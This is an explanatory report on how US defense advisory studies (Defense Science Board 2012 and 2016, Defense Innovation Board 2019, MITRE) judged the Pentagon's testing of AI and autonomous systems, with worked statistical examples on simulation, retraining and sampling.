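# What US defense advisory studies found wrong with the testing of AI and autonomy, and what was done about it

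## How the Pentagon tests weapons and who advises it on testing

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, tests a weapon before buying it in quantity. Test and evaluation means measuring what a system does under stated conditions, then judging what the results mean for a decision, such as whether to change the design or sign a production contract. Verification means checking the system against its specification, while validation means checking that it meets the user's need in realistic conditions. A missile that matches its specification exactly can still be useless to the soldiers who carry it. Together, these activities are called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

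This way of testing developed around aircraft, ships, missiles and vehicles. Since 2012, a series of advisory bodies has told the DoD that this approach does not suit software that learns from data or chooses its own course of action. Their criticisms make sense only to a reader who knows the usual testing process, and their influence depends on what advisers can require the DoD to do.

### From requirement to production

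Suppose the Army requires an anti-tank missile that two soldiers can carry and that hits a moving tank four kilometers away with nine shots in ten. A program office, the team that manages the purchase, turns this requirement into a specification and hires a contractor to design the missile. The DoD traditionally starts testing only once requirements and design have settled, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

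The program office also writes a test and evaluation master plan. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests systems. It explains that the plan contains the thresholds a system must reach, more ambitious objectives, the criteria for judging results and the points at which someone must make a decision. For the missile, hitting the target nine times in ten would be a threshold. The plan would also set how many missiles the testers fire, at what distances and in what weather.

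Developmental testing comes first. Contractor and government engineers look for faults and check progress against the specification. For a missile, they fire it from a fixed stand, shake it, freeze it, and send the design back when something breaks. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering sets policy for this stage and supervises the Test Resource Management Center. The center reviews budgets for test ranges, helps plan their needs thirty years ahead, and runs a central investment program. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, sets out these duties.

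In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel of outside experts, developmental testing checks a system against its design requirements, while operational testing checks it against operational intent. A missile that hits nine times in ten from a stand may hit six times in ten when a tired crew fires it at night through smoke. Each service has its own organization for operational testing, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Live-fire testing is separate and measures how lethal a weapon is and how well a system survives a hit.

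Production begins with a small quantity, called low-rate initial production. The U.S. Code defines this as the minimum needed to supply production-configured articles for operational tests, establish a production base and permit an orderly increase in output. If the planned quantity exceeds 10 percent of the total, the Secretary of Defense must state the reasons. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major program from going beyond that low rate until it has completed initial operational testing. The program doesn't have to pass, so the DoD can still buy a weapon that tested poorly.

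The service then fields the weapon. It declares initial operating capability when a regular unit can use the weapon effectively, and full operating capability, sometimes years later, when the weapon has performed all its intended missions. According to the National Academies, reaching full capability completes the system's testing and development.

### Why Congress wanted an outsider

A program office wants its weapon built, and the service that employs the testers usually does too. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test director) to address this conflict of interest. The President appoints the director from civilian life under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. Even so, GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1994) reported that the DoD was using low-rate production to buy weapons prematurely, and three decades later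 GAO still described programs that relied on optimistic assumptions about how a weapon would perform in its tests.

The services run the missile tests, while the director approves the operational test plans of major programs, judges whether the testing was adequate, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The director may send observers and see the test data, but has only an advisory role in developmental testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a summary of the statute. Contractors who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Tests based only on computer models or simulations do not count as operational testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*. This restriction matters for AI and autonomy because simulation is often the only affordable way to try a system in thousands of situations.

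In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by more than half, saying it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials responded that faster fielding would risk losing independent oversight (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). By August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

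A November 2025 memorandum directed the DoD to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements to field weapons sooner. The memorandum could not repeal the statutes on major programs, but the DoD now does much of its buying outside those programs. One faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, falls outside the director's formal mandate. In February 2026 the director's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

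### What the sequence takes for granted

The missile's path through testing rests on three assumptions. The first is that the requirement stays fixed long enough to test against. The second is that the missiles tested have the same configuration as the ones the Army will buy, which is why the law ties low-rate production to supplying missiles for the tests. The third is that the results still hold afterwards, so a missile that hit nine times in ten in May will do about as well in November. All three are roughly true for a missile. Rocket motors age and factories change suppliers, but these changes are slow and testers know to look for them.

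The performance of a learning system, meaning software whose behavior comes from data, is harder to measure. Suppose a drone carries an image classifier that marks tanks in video, and that the classifier is right 98 percent of the time over desert and 70 percent over snow. If nine-tenths of the test images show desert, it scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 percent. In a place with as much snow as desert, the same software scores 84 percent, because the score depends on the mix of images as well as on the software. The National Academies treat it as certain that models in use will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

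So the contractor retrains the classifier on pictures of snow. Accuracy over snow rises to 90 percent, but accuracy over desert slips to 93 percent because retraining changes internal numbers that the classifier also uses for desert. The average across both settings improves to 91.5 percent. However, the drone no longer carries the version that went through operational testing, and a unit still in the desert has a worse classifier than it had last month, which nobody will know without a new test. If the contractor retrains every month, a process built around one operational test before full production does not provide for testing the next eleven versions.

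The requirement also changes with new training examples, even if nobody amends a document. The examples are part of the specification because nobody can write down in advance what makes every possible picture a picture of a tank.

An autonomous system chooses among courses of action by itself within set bounds, and it need not learn. A robotic truck, for example, might pick its route by rules a programmer wrote. Its code stays the same from the test range to the battlefield, so testers can still assume a fixed configuration. But if the rules weigh twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a bridge is open, the radio is jammed, or a convoy is ahead, the truck can face 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a test range might stage a few hundred. Good choices in those few hundred are weak evidence about the rest unless the testers understand how the rules interact. A requirement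 to "choose a sensible route" is also hard to test, since reasonable officers may disagree about which route was sensible.

The National Academies say the existing test process has worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. GAO is more critical of the existing process. It found that major programs take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, and that traditional testing mostly reacts to problems late. GAO's evidence suggests that part of the complaint about AI is an older one about all software-heavy weapons, though retraining makes it harder to ignore.

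### Who advises, and why nobody has to listen

A federal advisory board is a panel of outsiders governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a charter, public notice of meetings and open records, with exceptions for secrets. Two boards matter most here. The Defense Science Board, created in 1956, had up to 40 members, most of them technical experts, and wrote in-depth studies of specific topics. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, had up to 20 members, generally from the private sector, and made broader recommendations, according to the magazine Aerospace America.

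Members of such boards can speak freely, but the boards depend on the department they advise. The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) sets the rules for the successor to both. The board works on written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering. The secretary or the deputy approves each member for one to four years, with annual renewal, and members serve without pay. A DoD official approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can adjourn it. According to the board's *Meetings* page, the under secretary typically signs and distributes a report after the members have voted on it. This gives the department a large say in who reads the report.

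Congress sometimes chooses the topic of a study instead. The Defense Science Board's *Current DSB Studies* lists work on future cyber warfare under a section of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, and the board's 2024 study of testing also began with a directive from Congress.

When Congress creates a commission, a statute sets its subject, its deadline and who appoints its members. Members of Congress chose most of the commissioners for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the others. Such a commission closes after it reports, so it cannot continue to push for its recommendations.

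The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, nonprofit bodies that work under an 1863 congressional charter. An agency requests and pays for a study, sometimes because Congress tells it to, but the Academies pick the committee that writes it. This makes the committee's members more independent of the agency than members of an advisory board are.

Federally funded research and development centers are private organizations that do long-term contract work for a government sponsor, using their own staff. For instance, the Systems and Analyses Center of the Institute for Defense Analyses provides analysis to the operational test director, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its analysts work with test data that outsiders rarely get, but they may need to criticize the methods of the office they work for.

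None of these advisers, including Academies committees, commissions and research centers, can give orders. Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, a federal advisory committee only advises, and officials who answer to the President and Congress make the decisions. Under the new board's charter, the under secretary "may act upon" its recommendations but does not have to. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee and later sat on the innovation board, told Aerospace America that both boards "merely give advice". A recommendation becomes binding when an official with authority orders it or Congress puts it into law.

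### The two boards in late 2026

The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board have merged into a new board. Hegseth approved the merger on January 29, 2026, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), which presented it as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". The Department of Defense's formal notice, *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (2026), transferred both missions to the new board and announced that the DoD would then terminate the old ones, but gave no date. The new board's charter, filed on February 25, 2026, expires after two years unless the DoD renews it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the board into law through its fiscal 2027 defense bill, but Aerospace America described that bill as stalled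 after a failed vote.

The Department of War announced a second round of appointments that brought the new board to 33 members. The board's first tasks concern a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and software delivery across the department, not AI testing. The innovation board used to meet in public and the science board in private, and Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that the DoD did not say which practice the merged board would follow. The board held a three-day closed meeting in May 2026, and the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) gives classified material as the reason. The board's charter does not require it to check what became of its predecessors' recommendations.

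### Five levels of adoption

Officials often accept a recommendation and then do little about it. In 2025 GAO recommended that the DoD require testers to have a say in acquisition strategies, the documents that set out how a program will buy its weapon. The DoD agreed, but in March 2026 it was still planning the policy revision, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

A recommendation can reach any of five stages on the way to being carried out. Suppose an advisory board recommends that an independent team test an image classifier already in use each time a contractor retrains it, before troops receive the new version.

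| Level of adoption | What happens to the invented recommendation |
|---|---|
| Restated in policy | A DoD strategy declares that retrained models should undergo fresh testing. No program manager has to do anything. |
| Made binding | A DoD instruction orders program managers to obtain the new test and names the office that must approve the release. |
| Given people and money | The Army hires twelve testers and pays for a set of labeled images that the contractor has never had. |
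| Used in practice | The testers examine the second version of the tank classifier before release, then the third. |
| Shown to improve testing | Records from several programs show that the new tests caught faults, such as the drop in accuracy over desert, that the old routine missed. |

The distinction between restating and binding follows GAO, which says that Department of Defense (DoD) policies require a course of action, while guidance is generally optional. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), a DoD instruction on operational and live-fire testing, is binding, but strategies and white papers are not. In March 2023, a DoD test official's white paper proposed testing as a continuum that begins when the military identifies a need. GAO found in 2025 that the idea was neither in policy nor in use across the department.

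A recommendation does not have to pass through the levels in order. A program manager may retest every new version even if no rule requires it, and an instruction may call for tests that nobody has the staff to run. There is also less evidence for the levels lower in the table. Anyone can read a published instruction, and budget documents show some of the money, but the DoD often does not release the test records that would show whether programs used the advice. To show that testing improved, one would also have to compare programs that followed the advice with programs that did not.

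## The Defense Science Board's studies of autonomy, 2012 and 2016

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) was a response to a March 2010 request from the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics, who then ran weapons buying for the DoD. The under secretary asked how the military could make more use of machines that act by themselves, and what special needs autonomy would create in testing and simulation. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had brought many drones and bomb-disposal robots into service, but people steered most of them by remote control. A task force led by Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory wrote the report.

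The task force was less concerned with testing than with the DoD's underuse of autonomy, which it blamed on poor design, scattered research and operators who did not trust the machines. It wanted the department to stop sorting vehicles by "levels of autonomy" and instead decide, for each phase of a mission, which decisions to leave to the person and which to the computer. Testers would then have to examine the operator and the machine together. If an operator must approve a drone's new route, for example, testing the drone alone does not show whether the operator can tell why it chose that route.

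The task force also reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. Combat units needed the systems urgently, so the DoD sent prototypes. As a result, the task force had hardly any record of the formal process failing on autonomous systems, which weakens the evidence for everything it said about testing. It was predicting problems based on how testers worked and what the new systems would do.

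Testers were used to repeating a test, measuring the response and comparing it with a written specification. That method doesn't suit an autonomous vehicle, which might take different routes to the same hill on two days and be right both times. The task force therefore wanted testers to judge whether the vehicle achieved the mission, and to predict its decisions well enough to recognize a bad one, though such predictions would always carry some uncertainty. It cited as a model Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which gave a confidence level and a basis for each answer.

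The Defense Science Board's most concrete example of a testing problem came from the test ranges. Safety officers there confine an unmanned vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If the vehicle leaves that path, they often abort the test, and in many cases the termination system damages or destroys the vehicle. A vehicle that chooses its own path could therefore be destroyed while working as intended. Missile ranges had a more flexible approach, calculating the danger to people and property from the ways a missile can fail. But that calculation requires a good model of how the vehicle behaves, and the Board found the models for autonomous vehicles too crude.

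The executive summary and the chapter on testing make different recommendations. In the summary, the task force told the under secretary to establish a research program on testing autonomy. In the chapter, it told him to review existing programs, including those of the Test Resource Management Center, to make sure they covered the subject. A review is much cheaper than a new program. Both list similar topics, such as how to define test cases when nobody can list all the conditions, and how to measure an operator's trust. Neither sets a date or a budget.

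The DoD's researchers did take up testing. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the department's research group on autonomy, cited the 2012 recommendation and listed testing as one of four research areas. In his *Autonomous Horizons* slides, Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist, credited the task force with shaping all four. A chart in Bornstein's briefing appears to show about $9 million for testing in a fiscal 2015 autonomy research budget of $149 million. The briefing listed the assessment of systems that learn as an enduring gap.

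### A study meant to speed up adoption

Frank Kendall, by then the under secretary, commissioned a second study in a memo of November 17, 2014, according to Inside Defense. He asked the board to identify the problems that the DoD must solve "to permit greater operational use of autonomy", as quoted by Tucker (2014) in *The Military’s New Year’s Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*. He also asked what machines could not yet do alone and when a person must step in. Kendall had already decided that he wanted more autonomy, so the members treated testing as one of several obstacles to it.

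Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen of the Software Engineering Institute led the group, and Bornstein was one of its two executive secretaries. Its more than fifty members included Murphy and Shields from the 2012 task force and people from Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and Lockheed. The group heard briefings from February to July 2015. The last round included the operational test director, Michael Gilmore, and a speaker from Israel Aerospace Industries. The group then met in closed session in Irvine, California, on August 17–28, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015).

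The members of the Defense Science Board's study stopped gathering information in August 2015. The resulting report, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), is dated June 2016, and C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported its public release only in late August, so the study's account of the technology was about a year old when outsiders could first read it.

The board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the DoD had to adopt it faster, partly because adversaries would. It saw trust as the obstacle, because commanders would not send out a machine they distrusted unless nothing else could perform the mission. But operators will misuse a machine if they trust it too much or too little. The board therefore wanted designers to make machines trustworthy and to give people a way to see, during a mission, whether a machine was still working within its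 limits.

### The case against the existing tests

The board relied on briefings, published work and its members' experience, and had no test data of its own. Some of its reasoning is much stronger than the rest.

The argument started from the fact that people watch most systems continuously and correct them when they stray. An autonomous vehicle may spend part of a mission without a radio link, and during that time it has to behave predictably in every situation within the range its designers planned for. Conventional testing cannot check its response to every possible input. This limit on testing is the best-supported part of the argument, because anyone can confirm it by counting the possible inputs, without field data.

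A machine that learns from experience will "outgrow" its first verification and validation, as the Defense Science Board put it, because its behavior comes to depend on what it has encountered and in what order. Two identical robotic trucks may drive differently after a month on different roads. An enemy could exploit this by staging misleading situations that "mis-train" the machine. The board's argument is sound for software that keeps learning in use, but not for software that the contractor freezes before delivery, which does not change until somebody retrains it. The board knew that a commander might limit a machine to what it had already learned, yet it prescribed the same continuous testing for both kinds of software.

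The board then argued that learning software has no single, known correct answer. For example, if a unit orders spare parts that three depots hold, several delivery plans will fill the order, and they differ in urgency, packing and transport. After more experience, the software may propose a better plan that nobody expected. Regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to check that the answers stay the same, would flag the improvement as a fault. Testers therefore need a way to score answers rather than an answer key. This is right about planning, but the board stated it too broadly, since whether a picture contains a tank has one correct answer regardless of how the classifier learned.

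Groups of machines are hard to test even when none of them learns, because they can show emergent behavior, a pattern that appears when many machines each respond to what they sense. A swarm of drones, for example, might spread out to search a valley with no central plan. Testers would have to show that the wanted pattern appears and that an enemy cannot provoke a harmful one. The second is much harder because it means ruling out every trick an enemy might try. The 2012 task force found no tools for predicting emergent behavior, and the 2016 board also offered none but called for research.

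The board most sharply criticized the separation between developmental and operational testing. Commercial developers build a core function, test it, give it to users and then add functions in small releases, testing between them. The DoD's sequence makes users wait for the finished product. The board called this "rigid" and in direct conflict with the best commercial practice. The conflict is plausible, but the board did not name any program that the separation had delayed or any fault that it had hidden.

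The board also did not address the reason for the separation, which is that the program office has a stake in its own weapon. If one team writes, tests and releases software every few weeks, it is unclear who can tell the Secretary of Defense that the software does not work. The board wanted red teams, the independent groups that attack a system as an adversary would, to work closely with a program while staying "independent in thought". Having operational testers join a program early on similar terms might have addressed the problem, but the board did not propose this.

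The Defense Science Board also gave three reasons why the DoD could not rely on industry to develop everything it needed. Companies can often simplify the surroundings in which a machine works, they can leave the hard cases to people, and they rarely face an intelligent enemy. The commercial practice of frequent releases and early users may well suit military software, but a good safety record in a warehouse is poor evidence of how a machine will perform when someone is trying to fool it.

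The board's last complaint was that engineers in some DoD programs build computer models to size a system and compare designs, then fail to update them as the design changes or after the system enters service. The board did not name the programs. If the board was right, the fault is serious, because the remedy it proposed depends on accurate models.

### Thousands of simulated cases, then a check on the range

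The remedy combines simulation with a limited number of live tests. Engineers model the machine, its surroundings and its likely enemies. They run the machine's software through thousands of random but realistic situations and compare the results statistically with the required standard. Testers then take the real machine to a range and stage corner cases, situations at the edges of what it should handle, such as the heaviest load on the steepest slope with no radio. If the real machine behaves as the simulated one did, they have grounds to trust the simulation for the cases they did not stage. If not, they correct the model or the machine and repeat the process.

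The board attached conditions to the use of simulation. The simulation has to be realistic enough for the program's purpose, its settings have to match the actual machine, and someone has to control changes to them. The DoD also needs the full source code of every model and all the data, or it will depend on the contractor to check the contractor's own product.

As evidence that the method works, the Defense Science Board wrote that unnamed commercial developers had used it successfully. It also cited Israel Aerospace Industries, which had run large numbers of digital experiments with Gazebo, a robot simulator. But it did not say how many runs there were or how many faults they exposed, and it did not compare the predictions with later performance in the field. Its other example came from a robotics contest held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where operators used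 Gazebo to predict what a robot was doing when the communications link could not keep up. That example shows the simulator was useful to operators, but it does not show that the method is adequate for certifying a weapon.

### A worked example

The board did no arithmetic on any of this. The figures below are an illustration and not the board's.

If a robotic truck's behavior depends on 20 conditions, such as slope, load, visibility and radio quality, and each condition has five settings, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A computer that simulated a thousand drives every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

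Testers can sample instead. Suppose the Army will accept the truck if it fails on fewer than 1 drive in 1,000. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent drives in a row without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3,000. A truck that fails more often would have an even smaller chance of completing that many, so roughly 3,000 drives without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the truck meets the requirement. If one drive fails, the number of drives needed rises to about 4,700.

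The board's preference for simulation is hard to dispute on grounds of cost and time. A range that can stage four drives a day would need 750 days to complete 3,000 drives. If a simulated drive takes ten minutes on one computer, a hundred computers can complete 3,000 in five hours.

The live tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If the Army stages 60 drives and the truck completes them all, those drives alone show only that the failure rate is probably below about 5 percent, which is some fifty times the required 1 in 1,000. They can also show that the simulator correctly predicted the truck's braking distance and choice of route in 60 situations, but the claim of 1 in 1,000 still depends on the simulator being right in all the others. For a missile, that is often a reasonable assumption, since drag and thrust usually change gradually between extremes. Software can work well at both extremes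 and badly in the middle, where a rule or learned boundary changes its behavior. The board required enough realism but did not explain how to determine how much that is.

The sample also has to match the conditions the truck will meet, and an enemy will try to make those conditions different. If the truck fails in only one of every 10,000 combinations, a random sample of 3,000 would probably miss the problem, and the truck would pass. But it would still fail in 9.5 billion combinations, and an enemy who finds one can use it repeatedly. The board's insistence on red teams at every stage makes sense because they search for these combinations deliberately.

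If the contractor then retrains the truck's software, the 3,000 drives will have tested only the old version. Their results may still be useful, since most of the truck's behavior may be unchanged, but a tester needs some reason to think so. Otherwise, the tester has to run another 3,000 drives. With a new version every month, that makes 36,000 drives a year, which is feasible in simulation but not on a test range. If the truck learns while it drives, even the first calculation is invalid, because the truck changes over the course of the 3,000 drives and they are not repeated trials of the same thing.

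### Checks that continue in service

Since no amount of testing beforehand would be enough, the board proposed doing part of the work while the machine was in service. One proposal was to add a second onboard processor that would run alongside the main one without controlling the machine. The board's precedent was Aegis, the Navy's combat system for warships, where an added processor lets operators see what a new function would do before the Navy builds it into the main system. On an autonomous vehicle, the second processor could check whether commands are valid and rehearse a mission. It could also record what the machine sensed and the sequence of decisions that followed, like the flight recorder on an airliner.

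A robot could also use an onboard simulator to test each incoming command, executing it only if the predicted result stayed within a set of rules. This would help catch both malicious and mistaken commands.

Monitors of this kind work well for explicit limits, such as "do not leave this area". They are less help in judging whether a route was sensible, which was the hard question. If the onboard simulator shares an error with the testers' simulator, bad decisions that passed in testing because of that error will pass again. The recorder may be more valuable, because it would supply evidence from actual use, which the board lacked.

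The Defense Science Board also wanted developmental and operational testing to become one continuing evaluation, with troops using test methods in their routine training. Each machine could come with a history of its training, much as a soldier has a service record. The board noted that people already trust other people, who also learn, and suggested that research on qualifying machines could start from how humans qualify. Bornstein described a small, earlier DoD study of licensing autonomous systems by task, and said no further work was planned after it ended.

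The board proposed trying out new test methods on logistics software first, since planners can quickly measure whether a delivery plan fills an order, and experienced logisticians can judge its quality. Developers would begin by releasing the core function. Later versions might predict what a unit will need, such as when bad weather is due in a week. Users would comment from the start, and a simulated environment would score each version automatically. If users found a version's behavior unacceptable, the developers would restore the previous one.

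Logistics is a sensible place to begin, and the board openly chose it because it is easy. The trial could show that frequent testing and frequent releases fit together inside the DoD. But the DoD would learn little from it about how to test a weapon whose mistakes are permanent, because a bad delivery plan can usually be withdrawn before it does much harm and a missile cannot. The board expected lessons from logistics to carry over to harder applications but did not explain how.

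### Who was supposed to act

Four of the study's 26 recommendations deal directly with testing or the models it needs.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Requested action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics | Require better engineering practice for all software-dominated systems, including early budgets for data, simulation and testing, red teams throughout, and upgrades that do not require retesting the whole system |
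| 3 | Operational test director, with the Office of Developmental Test and Evaluation | Establish a new approach to testing software that learns and adapts, drawing on commercial practice and experiments |
| 4 | "The DoD test and evaluation community" | Establish a new approach to testing autonomous systems over their whole life, with standards for continuous verification and validation |
| 5 | Under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics | Require programs to follow one consistent modeling and simulation strategy from design through service |

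The first and last recommendations were the most likely to be carried out, because the under secretary could order program offices to comply. Recommendation 3 went to two offices, and the board did not say which would decide if they disagreed. Recommendation 4 went to a community, which has no head and no budget. Recommendations 3 and 4 also overlap because many autonomous systems learn, so different people could have started developing much the same thing.

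The board also did not show that Recommendation 1 would work for software that learns, which was the software it worried about most. It hoped that modular design would avoid full retests. Engineers can often replace one module of ordinary software and retest only that module and its connections. But if they retrain the module that recognizes obstacles, the module that plans the route receives different information, and the truck may behave differently even though nobody changed the planner.

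The table of recommendations at the end of the study gives no deadlines or costs. The board did estimate costs for some programs: $80 million over five years for a DARPA competition on detecting intrusions into networks of everyday devices, $60 million over six years for another on vehicles that withstand cyberattacks, and $25 million a year for an effort to speed up air-attack planning. It gave no figure for the four recommendations on testing and models, although it wrote that the department-wide changes, including these four, mattered far more than any single program.

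Recommendation 9 called for the deputy secretary of defense to create an executive committee of senior officials that would oversee autonomous systems, make funds available to the services and ensure an "integrated approach to building trust". The same officials would also have been responsible for getting autonomous systems developed and fielded.

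## The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles of 2019 and its unfinished study of testing

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board published *AI Principles*, a short set of ethical recommendations for military AI. The DoD's 2018 AI strategy had promised guiding principles, and in July 2018 the department asked the board to help develop them. The board proposed that the DoD's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the DoD adopted these principles in 2020. Most of what the board found wrong with testing is in a much longer supporting document, also titled *AI Principles*.

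Under the "reliable" principle, each AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", meaning the tasks and conditions it is for, and the DoD should test its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout the system's life. For example, the tank classifier that did badly over snow scored 98 percent over desert. If the DoD declares desert to be its domain, 98 percent is the relevant score, and a commander knows not to use it in snow.

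Two other principles depend on testing. The board wanted people to remain responsible for what AI systems do. It said a commander's decision to use a system is like consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed, and a commander can't make an informed decision about a system whose behavior nobody has measured. The board also wanted people or automatic controls to be able to shut down a system that misbehaves, which requires testing whether the shutdown works.

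The study took 15 months. The board held expert discussions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It also held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a federal government shutdown forced it to cancel the one at Harvard. More than 100 experts contributed, including AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists, and the public sent almost 200 pages of comments. The board tried out the principles in a classified red-team session and a table-top exercise. One participant was Paul Nielsen, who had helped lead the Defense Science Board's 2016 study. This process was a good way to find out whether people could accept the principles, but the board based its argument about testing mostly on published research and an outside assessment it had requested.

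### Why the usual methods fall short

The Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI should be tested like everything else the DoD buys, but that traditional techniques were insufficient for some learning systems. It meant software that may respond differently to the same input, takes in a great many variables at once, or keeps learning in use.

The board said part of the trouble is that the domain of use can be "incredibly difficult" to define. It did not explain this at length, but the tank classifier illustrates the difficulty. People may describe its domain as "desert," but the classifier receives the brightness and color of each pixel. Dust on the lens, a low sun or a new kind of camouflage net may change those values more than flying to a different desert would. An order to test within the domain is of limited use if testers cannot tell which pictures belong to it. The board also wanted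 systems to detect when they had left their domain and then stop or ask a person for guidance. That would help, but the detector would also need testing, and the pictures that confuse the classifier may confuse the detector too.

The board distinguished frozen models from models that keep learning, which the Defense Science Board had failed to do in 2016. It concluded that models that keep learning would have to be verified within the system while it runs, and that this could have "substantial policy implications" for weapons that need a formal review. For instance, a weapon that lawyers approved in March might by June have learned behavior they never approved. Frozen models can be partly verified in advance, but the board found that they also need new techniques.

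Under its "traceable" principle, the board suggested that engineers automatically test a continually learning system with hypothetical cases and record its answers, since nobody can trace all the data it takes in. Suppose they show a classifier the same 500 pictures every week. If it gets 480 right in May and 430 in June, it has become worse at something, even if nobody knows which new data caused the change. The method can miss a fault that none of the 500 pictures reveals.

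Testers also need a right answer to compare with the software's output, and for some software there may be none. The board's example was predictive software that constantly receives new data. If such a program warns that a helicopter engine will fail within 20 flying hours, mechanics replace the engine, and nobody learns whether the warning was correct. The board wanted specific, objective measures of performance for these systems but did not propose any. It also warned that the incoming data may be impossible to verify.

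Frequent updates add another risk. The DoD might want to quickly retrain a model on new data in a war zone. The board wrote that without automatic checks on the data and on the choice of model and settings, the department could accumulate errors across its applications. For example, if a classifier labels 10,000 new pictures and gets 5 percent wrong, the next version may train on 500 false labels. Other programs that use the same labeled pictures will have the same errors in their data.

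The board also thought that the test organizations' existing ranges might be "insufficient, aging, or inadequate" for new systems. It wanted test and evaluation master plans to become more flexible, with repeated testing throughout a system's life, as in commercial software development. It acknowledged that this could make it harder to estimate what a system will cost to maintain. A program manager can budget for one large operational test, but can't easily predict how many retests will be needed over twenty years of software changes.

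The board was most pessimistic about testing AI systems that work together. Suppose one program finds vehicles in a video, a second tracks them, and a third recommends which to attack, and each is right 95 percent of the time in its own tests. If their errors were independent, all three would be right about 86 percent of the time (0.95³). But an error by the first program gives the second an input that its testers may never have tried, so the chain's performance can't be predicted from the separate scores. The board wrote that adequate testing of such combinations "may in fact be impossible" because there are too many possible states to test, model or simulate. Yet it also recommended greater reliance on modeling and simulation, along with red teams and new test designs. It did not explain how far simulation could be trusted for these combinations.

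The board suggested matching the amount of testing to the danger. A system that puts no life, well-being or property at risk may need little or no assurance, while one with lives at stake needs much more. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of testers, but the danger can change when people find new uses for software. A program that needs little testing to sort supply photographs would need more if somebody used it to sort targets. The board itself raised the problem of new uses when it called for records of who uses a system and why.

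### What MITRE found inside the DoD

The Defense Innovation Board asked the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, for a high-level assessment of AI testing in the DoD. MITRE's findings make up part of Appendix IV. MITRE called the analysis preliminary. It concentrated on the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that oversees the whole department, and did not attempt a full survey of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

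MITRE reasoned that because AI is software, the existing engineering standard for checking software applies to it. But AI is harder to evaluate because it depends heavily on data and its behavior is partly random. MITRE therefore wanted testing to run from data collection through maintenance in the field, which would blur the line between developmental and operational testing. It noted that the Defense Science Board had made a similar recommendation in 2016.

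Much of the assessment compares the DoD with companies such as Netflix, Amazon, Google and Facebook. These companies had spent about a decade building cloud systems for collecting and analyzing data, and controlled the flow of information from sensor to database. Their engineers could therefore develop, test and release new models quickly, and mistakes usually did little harm. The DoD had old computers, separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and many kinds of data with no common standard. It also could not control the places where it would fight, so it would struggle to collect enough relevant data for training and testing.

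Live A/B testing is MITRE's clearest example of a commercial method that the DoD cannot copy. A company gives some of its users a new version, leaves the others with the old one, and compares the results. An online store might show a new recommendation system to 100,000 customers and know by evening whether they bought more. MITRE objected that doing this with soldiers would expose them to unnecessary risk. Small samples are another obstacle. If two groups of crews each meet 20 enemy tanks in a month, a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time will identify about 18, and one that is right 95 percent of the time will identify about 19. That difference could easily be due to chance.

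MITRE still recommended that the DoD draw on industry by using secure commercial cloud services and adapting commercial test tools where possible. It also pointed to developers of self-driving cars, who have to test software that can kill people and were experimenting with artificial data and simulation. They are a better model for the DoD than the makers of a film recommendation service, although MITRE described their methods as at an early stage.

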